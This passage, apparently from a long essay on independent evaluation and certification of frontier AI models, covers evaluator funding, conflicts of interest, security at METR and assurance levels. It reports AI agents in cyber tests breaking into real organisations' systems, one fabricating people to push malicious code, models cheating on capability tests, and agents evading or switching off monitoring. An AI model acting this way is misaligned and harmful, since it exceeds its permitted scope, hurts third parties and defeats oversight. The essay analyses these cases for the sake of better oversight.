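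Governments could also pay for all of it from taxes. Evaluators would then not need developers' money, but they might still depend on developers for access. Anthropic, for example, left the British institute out of the tests of Mythos 5.1. A government may also want its country's AI companies to succeed, or may cut the budget after an election. A pooled fund paid for by a compulsory levy seems the best of these options, provided the companies can't choose who runs it. Until such a fund exists, donations compromise evaluators less than fees do.

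### There aren't many inspectors

Funding for AI inspectors is growing faster than their staff. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, so the six it placed at Anthropic are more than a tenth of its staff. Vals AI, a commercial company that tests models on industry-specific work, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million. Kevin Werbach, who runs an AI accountability centre at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the field is "not robust enough right now".

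Evaluators can't quickly solve this by hiring. A commentary in Fortune (2026) points out that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models. The author hopes the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require outside verification, will create a market that draws engineers and auditors out of those companies. Evaluators also need people who understand privacy, mental health, cybersecurity and physical safety, according to guidelines that Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology wrote with colleagues. The guidelines recommend that audits examine a company's incentives as well as its technology.

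The shortage makes it harder to copy Gujarat. A fund can't do much random assignment if three organisations are qualified and two of them are busy, and there may be nobody left to repeat the first inspector's tests. A developer with no legal duty to hire an evaluator can also drop one without finding a replacement, so scarcity doesn't give evaluators the bargaining power that it should in principle. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?"

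### Conflicts other than fees

On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers published an open letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of modern AI, was among them. The Straits Times reports that they set three minimum conditions:

- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
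- The evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them.
- It should accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

More than 200 people eventually signed. According to Jefferson Public Radio, they also wanted evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose their conflicts of interest. They suggested that each company admit several evaluation groups and give them all the same access as its own safety staff. Having several groups would make it possible to compare their results, much as the colleges did in Gujarat.

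Accenture probably fails the condition on other business. AI CERTS's *Anthropic’s Embedded Partnerships Power Enterprise Adoption* mentions a multi-year agreement between Anthropic and Accenture, which makes money by helping its clients use Anthropic's models. A damaging report on Claude could therefore cost Accenture sales as well as the evaluation contract, and V includes both. Accenture could reduce the conflict by keeping Faculty's evaluators away from its sales staff, but it would still profit from both kinds of work, as Andersen did at Enron.

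The researchers didn't ask for a ban on all payments from developers. A developer can meet the condition on rewards by promising a flat fee before the work starts, but still decline to hire the evaluator again. Rating agencies were in roughly this position after 2008.

Goodfire, the interpretability company that works inside OpenAI, has a different possible conflict of interest. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused because it thought it could do more good if it didn't sell. Refusing that much money is decent evidence of its motives. But if an evaluator's owners would like to sell to the company it inspects, V is the price of the whole business, and no plausible penalty for a false report would outweigh it. The letter's condition on ownership would apply only after the sale. An evaluator could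 address this in advance by promising not to sell itself to any developer for some years after inspecting it.

#### The charge against METR

METR appears to meet all three conditions, but it has attracted the most criticism. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replied that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. According to El Destape, it also refuses donations from employees of companies whose models it evaluates. Its founder, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its staff includes former employees of both companies and of Anthropic.

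Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes an accusation by a blogger, Kevin Bass, which Protos did not verify. Bass claims that METR ultimately relies on funding from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who invested in Anthropic, through foundations that benefit from his shares. Moskovitz said the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Forbes put the donated holding at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth more than $7 billion at the company's May valuation. The head of Coefficient Giving, one of the funders Bass names, said the shares did not literally go to his organisation.

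METR's reply deals with money from the companies, but not with money from people who own shares in them. A donor who owns shares would have a reason to want lenient reports, but neither Sacks nor Bass seems to have shown that METR wrote any. METR's record suggests it didn't, since it published an awkward finding about Anthropic's danger threshold in the month the company planned to go public. METR could resolve most of the remaining doubt by asking its large donors to disclose their holdings in AI companies and publishing the answers.

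The objection that evaluators hire former employees of developers is harder to answer, because nearly everyone with the right experience got it at a developer. Former colleagues may trust each other too readily or share assumptions about which risks matter. But someone who has trained models at OpenAI knows which logs to ask for, so banning former employees would make evaluators considerably less competent, though more independent.

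#### Shares and future jobs

Former employees may also still own shares, which Koivula and Tlaie note they often can't sell for some time after they leave. If an evaluator has $2 million in a developer's shares and her report lowers the price by 5%, she loses $100,000. The simplest rule is that nobody may inspect a company in which they own shares. In an evaluation organization with fewer than 50 staff, this might exclude the best-qualified person, but the organization could send her to inspect one of the developer's competitors instead.

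An evaluator may also hope to work for the developer later. This can influence her even without a job offer, since AI companies pay far more than nonprofits and she will meet her possible future managers every day. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act partly addresses this problem in financial auditing by barring a firm from auditing a listed company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit at that firm within the past year. A similar cooling-off period for AI evaluators would make it harder to reward a favorable report with a job, but it would also make recruitment harder, because few other employers need evaluators' skills. Barring evaluators for a year from joining companies they personally inspected seems a reasonable compromise, but barring them from joining any developer would probably go too far.

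Koivula and Tlaie also recommend rotation, so that no evaluator works with a single company for too long. This may keep evaluators from becoming friends with the people they inspect, but Gujarat already had a three-year limit when its auditors were inventing readings. Auditors still have a reason to be lenient when they know that their next client will also choose its own auditor.

### Could rivals inspect each other?

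A competitor doesn't need the developer's fees and has a strong incentive to find its faults. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results on 27 August. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's tests in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, mainly in long simulated conversations, and ran the same tests on two Claude models for comparison. An AI agent based on Claude played the user, and Claude also scored most of the results without being told which model it was judging.

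GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were often willing to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests, including planning terrorist attacks. All the models from both companies sometimes agreed too readily with the user, though o3 did so less than the others. But Anthropic also concluded that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models overall. This conclusion is more credible than the criticism because Anthropic had nothing to gain from praising a competitor.

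The two companies also shared their results before publication to avoid serious misunderstandings, and both knew that each was about to publish a report on the other's models. A company in that position may soften its criticism in the hope that its rival will do the same, and this kind of truce is easy to keep between only two companies. Even a competitor therefore has something to lose by publishing harsh findings.

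Access was limited too. Each company tested models that were already public, through the ordinary developer API, with some of the safety filters relaxed. Anthropic couldn't use tests that depended on reading the OpenAI models' private reasoning. Deeper access would be hard to arrange, because developers would be especially unwilling to give a rival their training data or an unreleased checkpoint.

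## What can go wrong when outsiders are let in?

A developer that won't show its training data to a rival may also hesitate to show it to an evaluator who works at that rival's offices. Developers also worry that hackers will steal from evaluators, that testing will cause damage, and that it will delay releases. No public report seems to document an evaluator passing a developer's secrets to a competitor. But in 2026 someone stole an access key for AI models from METR, and models broke into real companies' systems during tests that outside firms had set up.

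### Secrets that rivals would want

Training a frontier model involves many decisions, such as how to arrange the network, which data to include and what to reward, and a wrong guess can waste weeks of very expensive computing. A rival who learned which choices had worked could skip many of the experiments, and learning which had failed would save almost as much. People carry much of this know-how in their heads, and Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who reviews several companies could transfer it without meaning to. For example, if she had seen a training method fail at OpenAI and an engineer at Anthropic mentioned a plan to try it, she might give the failure away just by raising an eyebrow.

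Inspectors need many of the facts that developers keep secret. If a developer rewarded a model for reasoning that looked harmless, an inspector should trust its chain of thought less. If a new architecture lets a model do more of its thinking without writing it down, the inspector needs to know that before relying on what it writes. Other secrets would mainly help criminals. An evaluator who studies a model's safety filters learns how to get past them, and if that knowledge leaked, it would endanger the public as well as the company's profits.

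In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that AI companies feared staff from embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Its sources said the precautions under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

Reuters named no case of an evaluator carrying secrets to a rival, though OpenAI's investigators reportedly suspected Ryan Greenblatt of leaking to the press, which he denies. The lack of a named case is only weak evidence that evaluators are safe, because employee-like access is very new and secrets passed on in conversation leave no trace. But developers already face a larger risk of the same kind from their own staff. California law voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a researcher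 who knows far more than any evaluator can usually resign and start work at a rival. Six METR employees add little to that risk, although it matters that their employer, unlike a departing researcher's, works with both companies at once.

### Thieves at METR

An honest evaluator can still lose secrets to a hacker. METR has keys to unreleased models and transcripts of the models' private reasoning, and only a small staff to protect them. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year.

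In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in an app that AI had helped write silently disabled the login, which left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker took a key to METR's account for public models and used it for three weeks, spending about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations often use huge amounts of computing and produce odd errors, and because it had no bill to pay. The researcher had no access to sensitive data, and METR found no sign that the attacker got anything beyond the key.

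Then in May somebody warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to get access to frontier models. METR turned off nearly all its public services. Around the same time, its public transcript viewer had a bug that could expose unpublished data. The viewer's database should have contained only material about public models, but METR had accidentally included some sensitive output, a category that covers private models and hidden chains of thought. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid a reward. The attackers had also probed the viewer in passing, but METR says it has no evidence that they found the bug or read anything private. METR had taken the viewer down during the attack and restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw.

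According to METR, the thieves got free computing and no secrets, though they could have accessed some sensitive transcripts. METR doesn't report that anything about architectures or training was exposed. Its own security contractor checked the findings on the March theft, and several AI companies saw the post before publication and suggested minor wording changes. Nobody fully independent has confirmed the account, but it is fairly credible because it embarrasses METR.

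In February, METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) described extensive controls, including approved devices and automatic monitoring for signs of a break-in. A month later, a researcher put a key on a server that those controls didn't cover. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal systems, and set up monitoring for unusual use of its keys.

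### Tests that reached real companies

Irregular, a security firm with offices in Israel and the United States, tests models' hacking skills for several leading developers. In a typical exercise, the model has to break into an invented company's network and find a hidden piece of information. In 2026, models from four developers went outside the exercises and got into the systems of real organisations.

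Anthropic seems to have discovered this first. After OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its past test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests that day, and had found three incidents by the next day. The earliest was from April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in an offline simulation, but the machines were connected to the internet.

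In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data, and carried on after it recognised that the company was real. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it recognised what it had done. Anthropic told Irregular and contacted the victims on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic promised to monitor test transcripts more closely and to check the firms it hires more strictly.

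Irregular told OpenAI about a similar case on 29 July, according to OpenAI (2026). In early August, Meta confirmed in a statement to CNN, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, that its Muse Spark model had exploited a security hole at another company. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, but the public learned of this only in September, when the Wall Street Journal reported it. Irregular said it had informed the affected developers in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

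According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said it had alerted the three companies but had no need to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended. Gemini did stop each time, but only after it had got in, and because Google didn't announce the case, other testing firms couldn't learn from it.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single exercise, in which the invented company's name happened to match a little-known real domain. But Anthropic described three different exercises, so the open internet connection looks like the more general fault. Irregular says nobody noticed the incidents because they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and because the logs of a hacking test look suspicious even when the test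 is running as intended. Anthropic's figures are consistent with this. Its three incidents took place in six of 141,006 runs, so a reviewer who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had only about a 4% chance of finding one.

Irregular disabled the exercise, expanded its manual review and created a team to challenge its own assumptions about containment. Its co-founder, Omer Nevo, told Calcalist (*We still have a lot to improve*) that more research was needed on tools to prevent damage. The firm also cut off internet access entirely until it has a new way to contain models, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, told Semafor that keeping models off the internet during tests was a matter of "basic control measures".

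On 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began an evaluation in which seven models attempted a hacking exercise 122 times in all. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to argue for it, but the human in charge of the project refused to accept the code.

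AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped everything within about an hour. The institute found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. It blamed several of its own choices: its staff hadn't told the agents what they mustn't do online, nobody was monitoring the runs live, and a mistake in some instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. AISI is now restricting internet access, adding live monitoring, and checking that its tasks can be solved as intended. It published an update on these changes on 1 October (AISI, 2026).

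### Who was responsible?

Meta's spokesperson attributed its incident to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Google's head of security engineering, Heather Adkins, mentioned how the testing firm had changed its processes, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*. OpenAI also pointed to a misconfigured environment, but said it would review its own rules for outside tests, including how it handles requests for internet access and when a test must stop. Anthropic said that it and Irregular had misunderstood each other, that either could have caught the misunderstanding, and that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Irregular accepted that it had overlooked the real domain and called for clearer documentation of each test.

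Anthropic's position is the most convincing. The tester controls the network, but the developer supplies a model without its usual safeguards, which Anthropic says would have blocked what its models did. Either side could have checked whether a supposedly sealed machine could reach the internet. They could agree in their contract who makes that check before each run, who watches the logs, and who can stop the test. They could also set a deadline for warning victims, because a company that a model broke into in April shouldn't have to wait until late July to hear about it.

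These cases are a good argument for better containment, but a weaker one for keeping outsiders away. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test that OpenAI ran itself. Each additional tester is another place where models run without safeguards, and a popular testing firm can spread one mistake to several developers. But because the developers shared a firm, Anthropic's discovery led to repairs for all of them. Anthropic and AISI both said they hoped METR would review their incidents, which will add to the work of a small organisation.

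### The days before a release

The AEF-1 standard says an evaluation often needs 20 business days, which is a long time in this industry. It would have taken up more than half of the seven weeks between when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and when it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Long evaluations also occupy the developer's staff, who have to supervise the evaluators and answer their questions. And if the new model is safer than the one it replaces, a delay keeps customers on the less safe model.

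So far, though, testing has usually had to fit the release schedule. SecureBio lost one of its five agreed days with Astra. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run at least thousands of simulations before a release. The firm doesn't say that haste caused its mistakes, but such a schedule leaves little time to check the network or read a transcript that goes wrong after several hundred steps. With more time, evaluators can also repair a faulty test and run it again.

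The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how extra days can change the evidence investigators see. METR and Redwood first planned to spend only two days at OpenAI, according to Reuters. They received the more complete set of transcripts on the last of their three visits, so a two-day investigation would have had to rely mostly on the transcripts OpenAI originally selected.

Developers can avoid much of the delay by letting evaluators start earlier. An evaluator who gets a checkpoint during training can build and debug her tests before the final model exists, then use the last days to check whether the results still hold. Some late testing is still needed because the final stages of training can change a model's behaviour. Charnock and colleagues also suggest standard terms to shorten negotiations and a liaison at the developer to coordinate the work.

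### Safeguards and what they cost

When METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's internal monitoring last summer, the escorts and on-site devices made it hard to remove files. The researchers could still do useful technical work, and CNA reports that they found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this. An escort would interfere more with an interview, especially at a company that has just dismissed researchers after investigating their contacts with outsiders. A developer can also usually see what people do on its laptops, so evaluators can't easily hide their suspicions from it until they have enough evidence.

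Need-to-know rules limit how much any one person can leak. At METR, only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its answers, which leaves fewer colleagues able to catch their mistakes. The researchers refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even among themselves, and new staff practise deflecting awkward questions in mock conversations. METR also tells its staff to avoid sweeping comments about developers except in official communications, so the public hears less from some of the best-informed people in the field.

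A developer that applies need-to-know rules to its embedded evaluators gives up the main benefit of employee-like access. The proposal to bar evaluators from working at two developers at once would do little harm if it applied to individuals, since METR could send different people to each. If it applied to organisations, METR would have to leave either Anthropic or OpenAI, and the public would lose one of the few bodies able to compare them.

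With secure remote access to the developer's servers, the evaluator logs in through a temporary account that expires automatically, and the system records every file she opens. If METR's sensitive transcripts had stayed on such servers, its public viewer couldn't have exposed them. But the developer may see her test questions and could train later models to pass them. Cryptographers are working on methods that would protect both sides. One is the secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer where the evaluator's test can run on the developer's model without either side seeing the other's material. Charnock and colleagues say such tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently before companies can rely on them at scale.

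Confidentiality agreements are cheaper, and they probably deter evaluators who want to keep working in a small field. But they can't undo a leak, and a broad agreement can suppress findings. Reuters saw a contract that could stop an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

Limited redaction does less harm, particularly when the evaluator can disclose what kind of material is missing. Often an evaluator can publish a conclusion without revealing the developer's secret. For example, she could write that a training method makes a model's chain of thought less reliable without explaining how the method works. Readers would have to trust her on the details, but they would know not to rely on the model's written reasoning. Evaluators may still censor themselves before the developer removes anything. METR and Redwood said they considered the risk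 of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents when they wrote and redacted their report on the Hugging Face attack.

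## What does a certificate show, and when does it mislead?

When part of an inspector's evidence must stay secret, readers have to rely on her conclusion. Someone who sees only a certificate knows even less, because a pass can mean very different things depending on what the certifier examined. AI companies can already get certificates for how they manage their work, but nobody appears to offer a widely accepted certificate for how a frontier model behaves.

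### What certification adds to an evaluation

An evaluator can report that a model misbehaved in three tests out of a thousand and stop there. A certifier has to decide whether that is good enough, and for this she needs several things that an evaluator can do without:

- a named standard that buyers can look up
- a defined object, such as one version of a product
- a decision rule that fixes in advance which results pass
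- an expiry date
- a body that answers for the decision and can withdraw the certificate

Frontier AI has very few agreed criteria for certification. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that there was no generally accepted set of criteria detailed enough for auditing it. Most official work covers how to test rather than what counts as passing. NIST, the US standards institute, has proposed a standard for testing AI, but it is a general framework and isn't expected to prescribe methods. In July 2026 a network of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union issued guidance for outside evaluators, NAAIMES (2026), which AISI describes as the network's first best-practice document. The guidance should make different evaluators' results easier to compare, but a certifier would still have to decide which results are acceptable.

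It's also hard to define what a certificate covers. A model's weights are easy to identify, but customers use them with hidden instructions, filters and software tools, and results from testing ordinary users' requests may not apply to criminals' requests. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), therefore advises evaluators to state the contexts to which their results apply.

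METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows why the decision rule matters. Suppose a standard allowed the release of models with a time horizon under 40 hours. If the certifier counted the model's cheating as failure, its time horizon would be 11 hours and it would pass, but if she counted cheating as success, its time horizon would be over 270 hours and it would fail. Developers set their own danger thresholds, but they can rewrite them, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy.

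A certifier could avoid some of these problems by certifying one specific claim instead of a whole model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's own safety claims. Apollo's four claims at OpenAI follow the same approach. But a developer will prefer claims it expects evaluators to verify.

Nobody licenses frontier AI auditors or can bar them from practising. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", similar to the body that oversees the auditors of US listed companies, with the power to revoke auditors' accreditation. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the EU's AI Office held on the qualifications and independence outside evaluators need.

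### Certifying how a company is run

AI companies can get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard covers a company's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures it uses to run its AI work. The company has to assess risks and the effects of its systems on people, keep records, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. It chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers and which of the standard's suggested controls apply, though it must justify leaving any out. The certifier reads the documents, interviews staff and checks a sample of records. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

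A product certifier, by contrast, tests samples of the product itself, such as a vacuum cleaner's battery, against limits that apply to every manufacturer. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no such limits on how often a model may lie or how well it may write malicious software. Two companies could follow the same certified procedure, and one could release a model that the other would have held back. The international rules for certifiers forbid companies to use a management-system mark in a way that suggests that a product itself conforms.

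Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained this certificate. If Anthropic kept it for the usual three years, it was still certified in 2026, when Claude models broke into real organisations during misconfigured tests. The standard doesn't require that a model never leave its test environment, so the break-ins wouldn't mean that the certifier had made a mistake.

A buyer still learns that somebody is responsible for AI risk at the company and that records exist, which can be useful. One of the suggested controls is a plan for telling a system's users about incidents, and a certifier who checked such a plan at OpenAI might have noticed that the company had no working deadline for warning people. But the plan need not have covered the Australian agency whose portal OpenAI's agent broke into, because the agency was not a user.

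### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

Koivula and Tlaie offer Germany's technical inspection associations, known as TÜV, as a model for AI. The associations trace back to a boiler explosion in 1865, after which factory owners organised inspections of their own boilers. Those inspectors examined the boilers themselves, but more than a century later TÜV Rheinland certified a manufacturer without testing its products.

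Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French maker of breast implants. European law required an outside certifier, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, which assessed its quality system and later the design file for the implants. The file listed a medical-grade silicone gel, but for years PIP filled many of the implants with a much cheaper industrial gel.

TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected the company's business records or had the implants tested, and the law didn't specifically require it to do either. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that his staff had hidden the evidence before the visits.

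Surgeons noticed the problem first, because the implants ruptured unusually often. The French regulator inspected the factory in March 2010, found the industrial gel and took the implants off the market. By then several hundred thousand women around the world had received them. A French court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013.

The courts disagreed about how much TÜV should have noticed. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that the company wasn't using the approved gel. In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but that a certifier with evidence that a device might not comply had to take all necessary steps to find out. Germany's highest civil court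 then rejected Schmitt's claim because it saw no sign that TÜV had such evidence.

In 2020 the same German court ruled in another case that a certifier could in principle owe damages to patients. In France, a court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed this in 2015, and in 2021 the Paris court of appeal found that TÜV had been negligent. TÜV has always maintained that PIP deceived it, which is true, but a patient could reasonably have thought the certifier's job was to catch a manufacturer that lied about its materials. An AI certifier might face the same argument from someone harmed by a certified model, and would probably wait years to learn how a court would decide it.

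In September 2013 the European Commission recommended that certifiers of medical devices make unannounced visits at least once every three years. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices requires certifiers to make such a visit at least once every five years and to test a sample of the devices. An AI certifier could similarly buy ordinary access to a product under another name and run her private tests on it, or choose without warning which week's logs to read. This would make it harder for the company to prepare a better-behaved version for her.

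### Four levels of assurance

A patient who read TÜV's certificate could not have told how thorough the inspection had been. Brundage and colleagues want every AI audit report to state how confident the auditor is in her conclusions, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Access | Duration | What the auditor can conclude | What she may miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
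| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of a model with filters on or off, plus a little private information | A few weeks to a few months | This system has no glaring problem | Skills that are hard to bring out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Internal safety arguments, samples of data and logs, decision records and interviews | At least several months | The company did what it claimed in the areas she sampled | Problems outside the sample, hidden systems and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
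| AAL-3, high | All models, with authority to examine any system or decision | Several years | Her conclusions about the company as a whole are very likely true | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | The same, plus tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware and short-notice inspections | Continuous | The company is complying even if it has tried to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

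Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are rough estimates. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, and think the most advanced developers should soon aim for AAL-2. They admit that some other fields wouldn't count an AAL-1 inspection as an audit. SecureBio's four days with Astra were shorter than even the few weeks that AAL-1 usually takes. METR's team at Anthropic seems to have enough access for AAL-2, but not the authority to examine whatever it likes, which AAL-3 requires. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but they called both dates uncertain.

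An auditor at AAL-2 assumes the company is not actively deceiving her. She can still find sloppiness, cherry-picked test results and rules that staff ignore, which are probably more common than fraud. But a company as determined as PIP might deceive her. At AAL-3 she still assumes the monitoring works, and that assumption could be wrong even if every employee is honest. California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company's own agents could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

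Auditors at AAL-4 would not rely on either assumption. Several teams, selected independently, would check each other's work. They would look for tampering in the records and the chips, destroying a few chips to examine them. They would also offer rewards to whistleblowers who revealed computing power the company hadn't accounted for. This much effort makes sense when the people relying on the result expect cheating. Brundage and colleagues have in mind an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China, where neither government would accept the word of the other's companies.

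At any level, a company can refuse to show the auditor something. Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should count a refusal without good reason against the company, as auditors do in other fields. TÜV could have applied this rule to PIP if it had asked for the invoices and PIP had refused.

### A standard for evaluators

An assurance level indicates how closely an evaluator examined a system, but readers also need to know whether the evaluator was free to report the findings. AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, addresses this by requiring that the developer have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator and that the evaluator disclose potential conflicts of interest. According to Brundage and colleagues, it also requires that payment not depend on the results and that evaluators be free to choose their methods. Evaluators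 answer a checklist about these conditions, but a model could still perform very badly in an evaluation that met all of them.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out gaps in the checklist. One question on the checklist is whether anyone working on the evaluation is also employed by the developer or a direct competitor, but there is no question about whether they left such a job last month or have a job offer. Someone who worked on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, and METR could still correctly answer "No". By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

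Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosures section of METR's own report. METR deserves credit for disclosing them even though the checklist had no question about them, but the standard also has to work for evaluators who would rather not disclose such talks. Adding a question about recent jobs and current offers would fix this.

AEF-1 also allows an evaluator to have financial ties to the developer's rivals. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still owns a stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the work for that reason alone. Two American heart associations have a stricter rule. Bak-Coleman notes that they don't let guideline panel members vote on recommendations that affect a competitor of a company the members have ties to.

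The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the open letter that researchers published in September, supports AEF-1 as one example of the standards the field needs but says that far more work is necessary. It also calls for a time limit on the redaction process, direct contact between evaluators and the company's board, and protection against retaliatory lawsuits. A disclosure only warns readers that an evaluator might have had a reason to withhold bad news, while these conditions would let her publish it.

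### What happens when the product changes?

Suppose a certifier examines version 1 of an AI assistant and, in March, issues a certificate covering four claims. In April the company relaxes a safety filter because customers complained about unnecessary refusals. In May it gives the assistant a web browser and the ability to run code. In June its staff start using a newer checkpoint for their own work, while customers stay on version 1.

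| Claim certified in March | After the filter change | After the new tools | After staff adopt the newer checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| With safeguards off, the model can't carry out a complete cyberattack | Survives | Lapses, because the tools may supply what the model lacked | Survives for version 1 only |
| The product blocks at least 98% of the harmful requests in a private test | Lapses until somebody repeats the test | Lapses, because harmful instructions can now also arrive through web pages | Survives for customers |
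| The assistant stays within the user's task when it edits files | Probably survives | Lapses for any work that uses the new tools | Survives for version 1 only |
| The company followed its release procedure for version 1 | Survives as a statement about March | Survives, but doesn't cover the decision to add tools | Survives, but doesn't cover the decision to use the checkpoint |

A small change to a filter can let many more harmful requests through, even if nobody changes the model. If the certifier sent 2,000 harmful requests in March and the product blocked 1,980, it passed with 99%. If it blocks only 1,920 of the same requests in April, it fails with 96%, and four times as many get through. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of change "configuration drift". A certifier who only confirmed that customers were still using the same model weights would miss it.

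The new tools affect more of the claims. A model that can't break into a network from memory may be able to look up a recently published flaw, or find a password, as one of OpenAI's agents did before the attack on Hugging Face. The certifier could keep some of her earlier evidence, such as how the assistant handles files, but would have to repeat the tests of whether it can hack and whether it stays within its task.

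The certificate is most likely to mislead people in June, even though its claims about version 1 are still true. Readers may think it covers the company's most dangerous system, which is now the one that only staff can use. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, for instance, ran on an unreleased model. A certifier could have approved all of OpenAI's public products that month without testing that model.

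Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate name the model version, safety settings and form of release it depends on, along with the changes that would require a new inspection. Companies would warn the certifier of such changes in advance. Aviation has a similar rule, under which an organisation that no longer meets the conditions of its approval because of a change must apply to amend it. But the researchers concede that there is no agreement yet on how large a change has to be, and that a certifier shouldn't overreact to small ones. For the invented assistant, these triggers would be reasonable:

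- Any change to a filter starts an automatic repeat of the private test, and a result below 98% suspends the claim.
- A tool that lets the assistant act in a new way requires new tests of its abilities and behaviour before customers get it.
- New weights require a new inspection, and if the company wants a claim about its internal use, that inspection has to come before staff connect the model to the internet.
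- A serious incident anywhere in the company starts a review, even if the certified product wasn't involved.
- The certificate ends after a year in any case.

An expiry date only helps if somebody enforces it. The American company TRUSTe sold privacy seals for websites to display and told the public that it checked the holders every year. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped this check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled the case for $200,000.

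### Do certificates make anyone safer?

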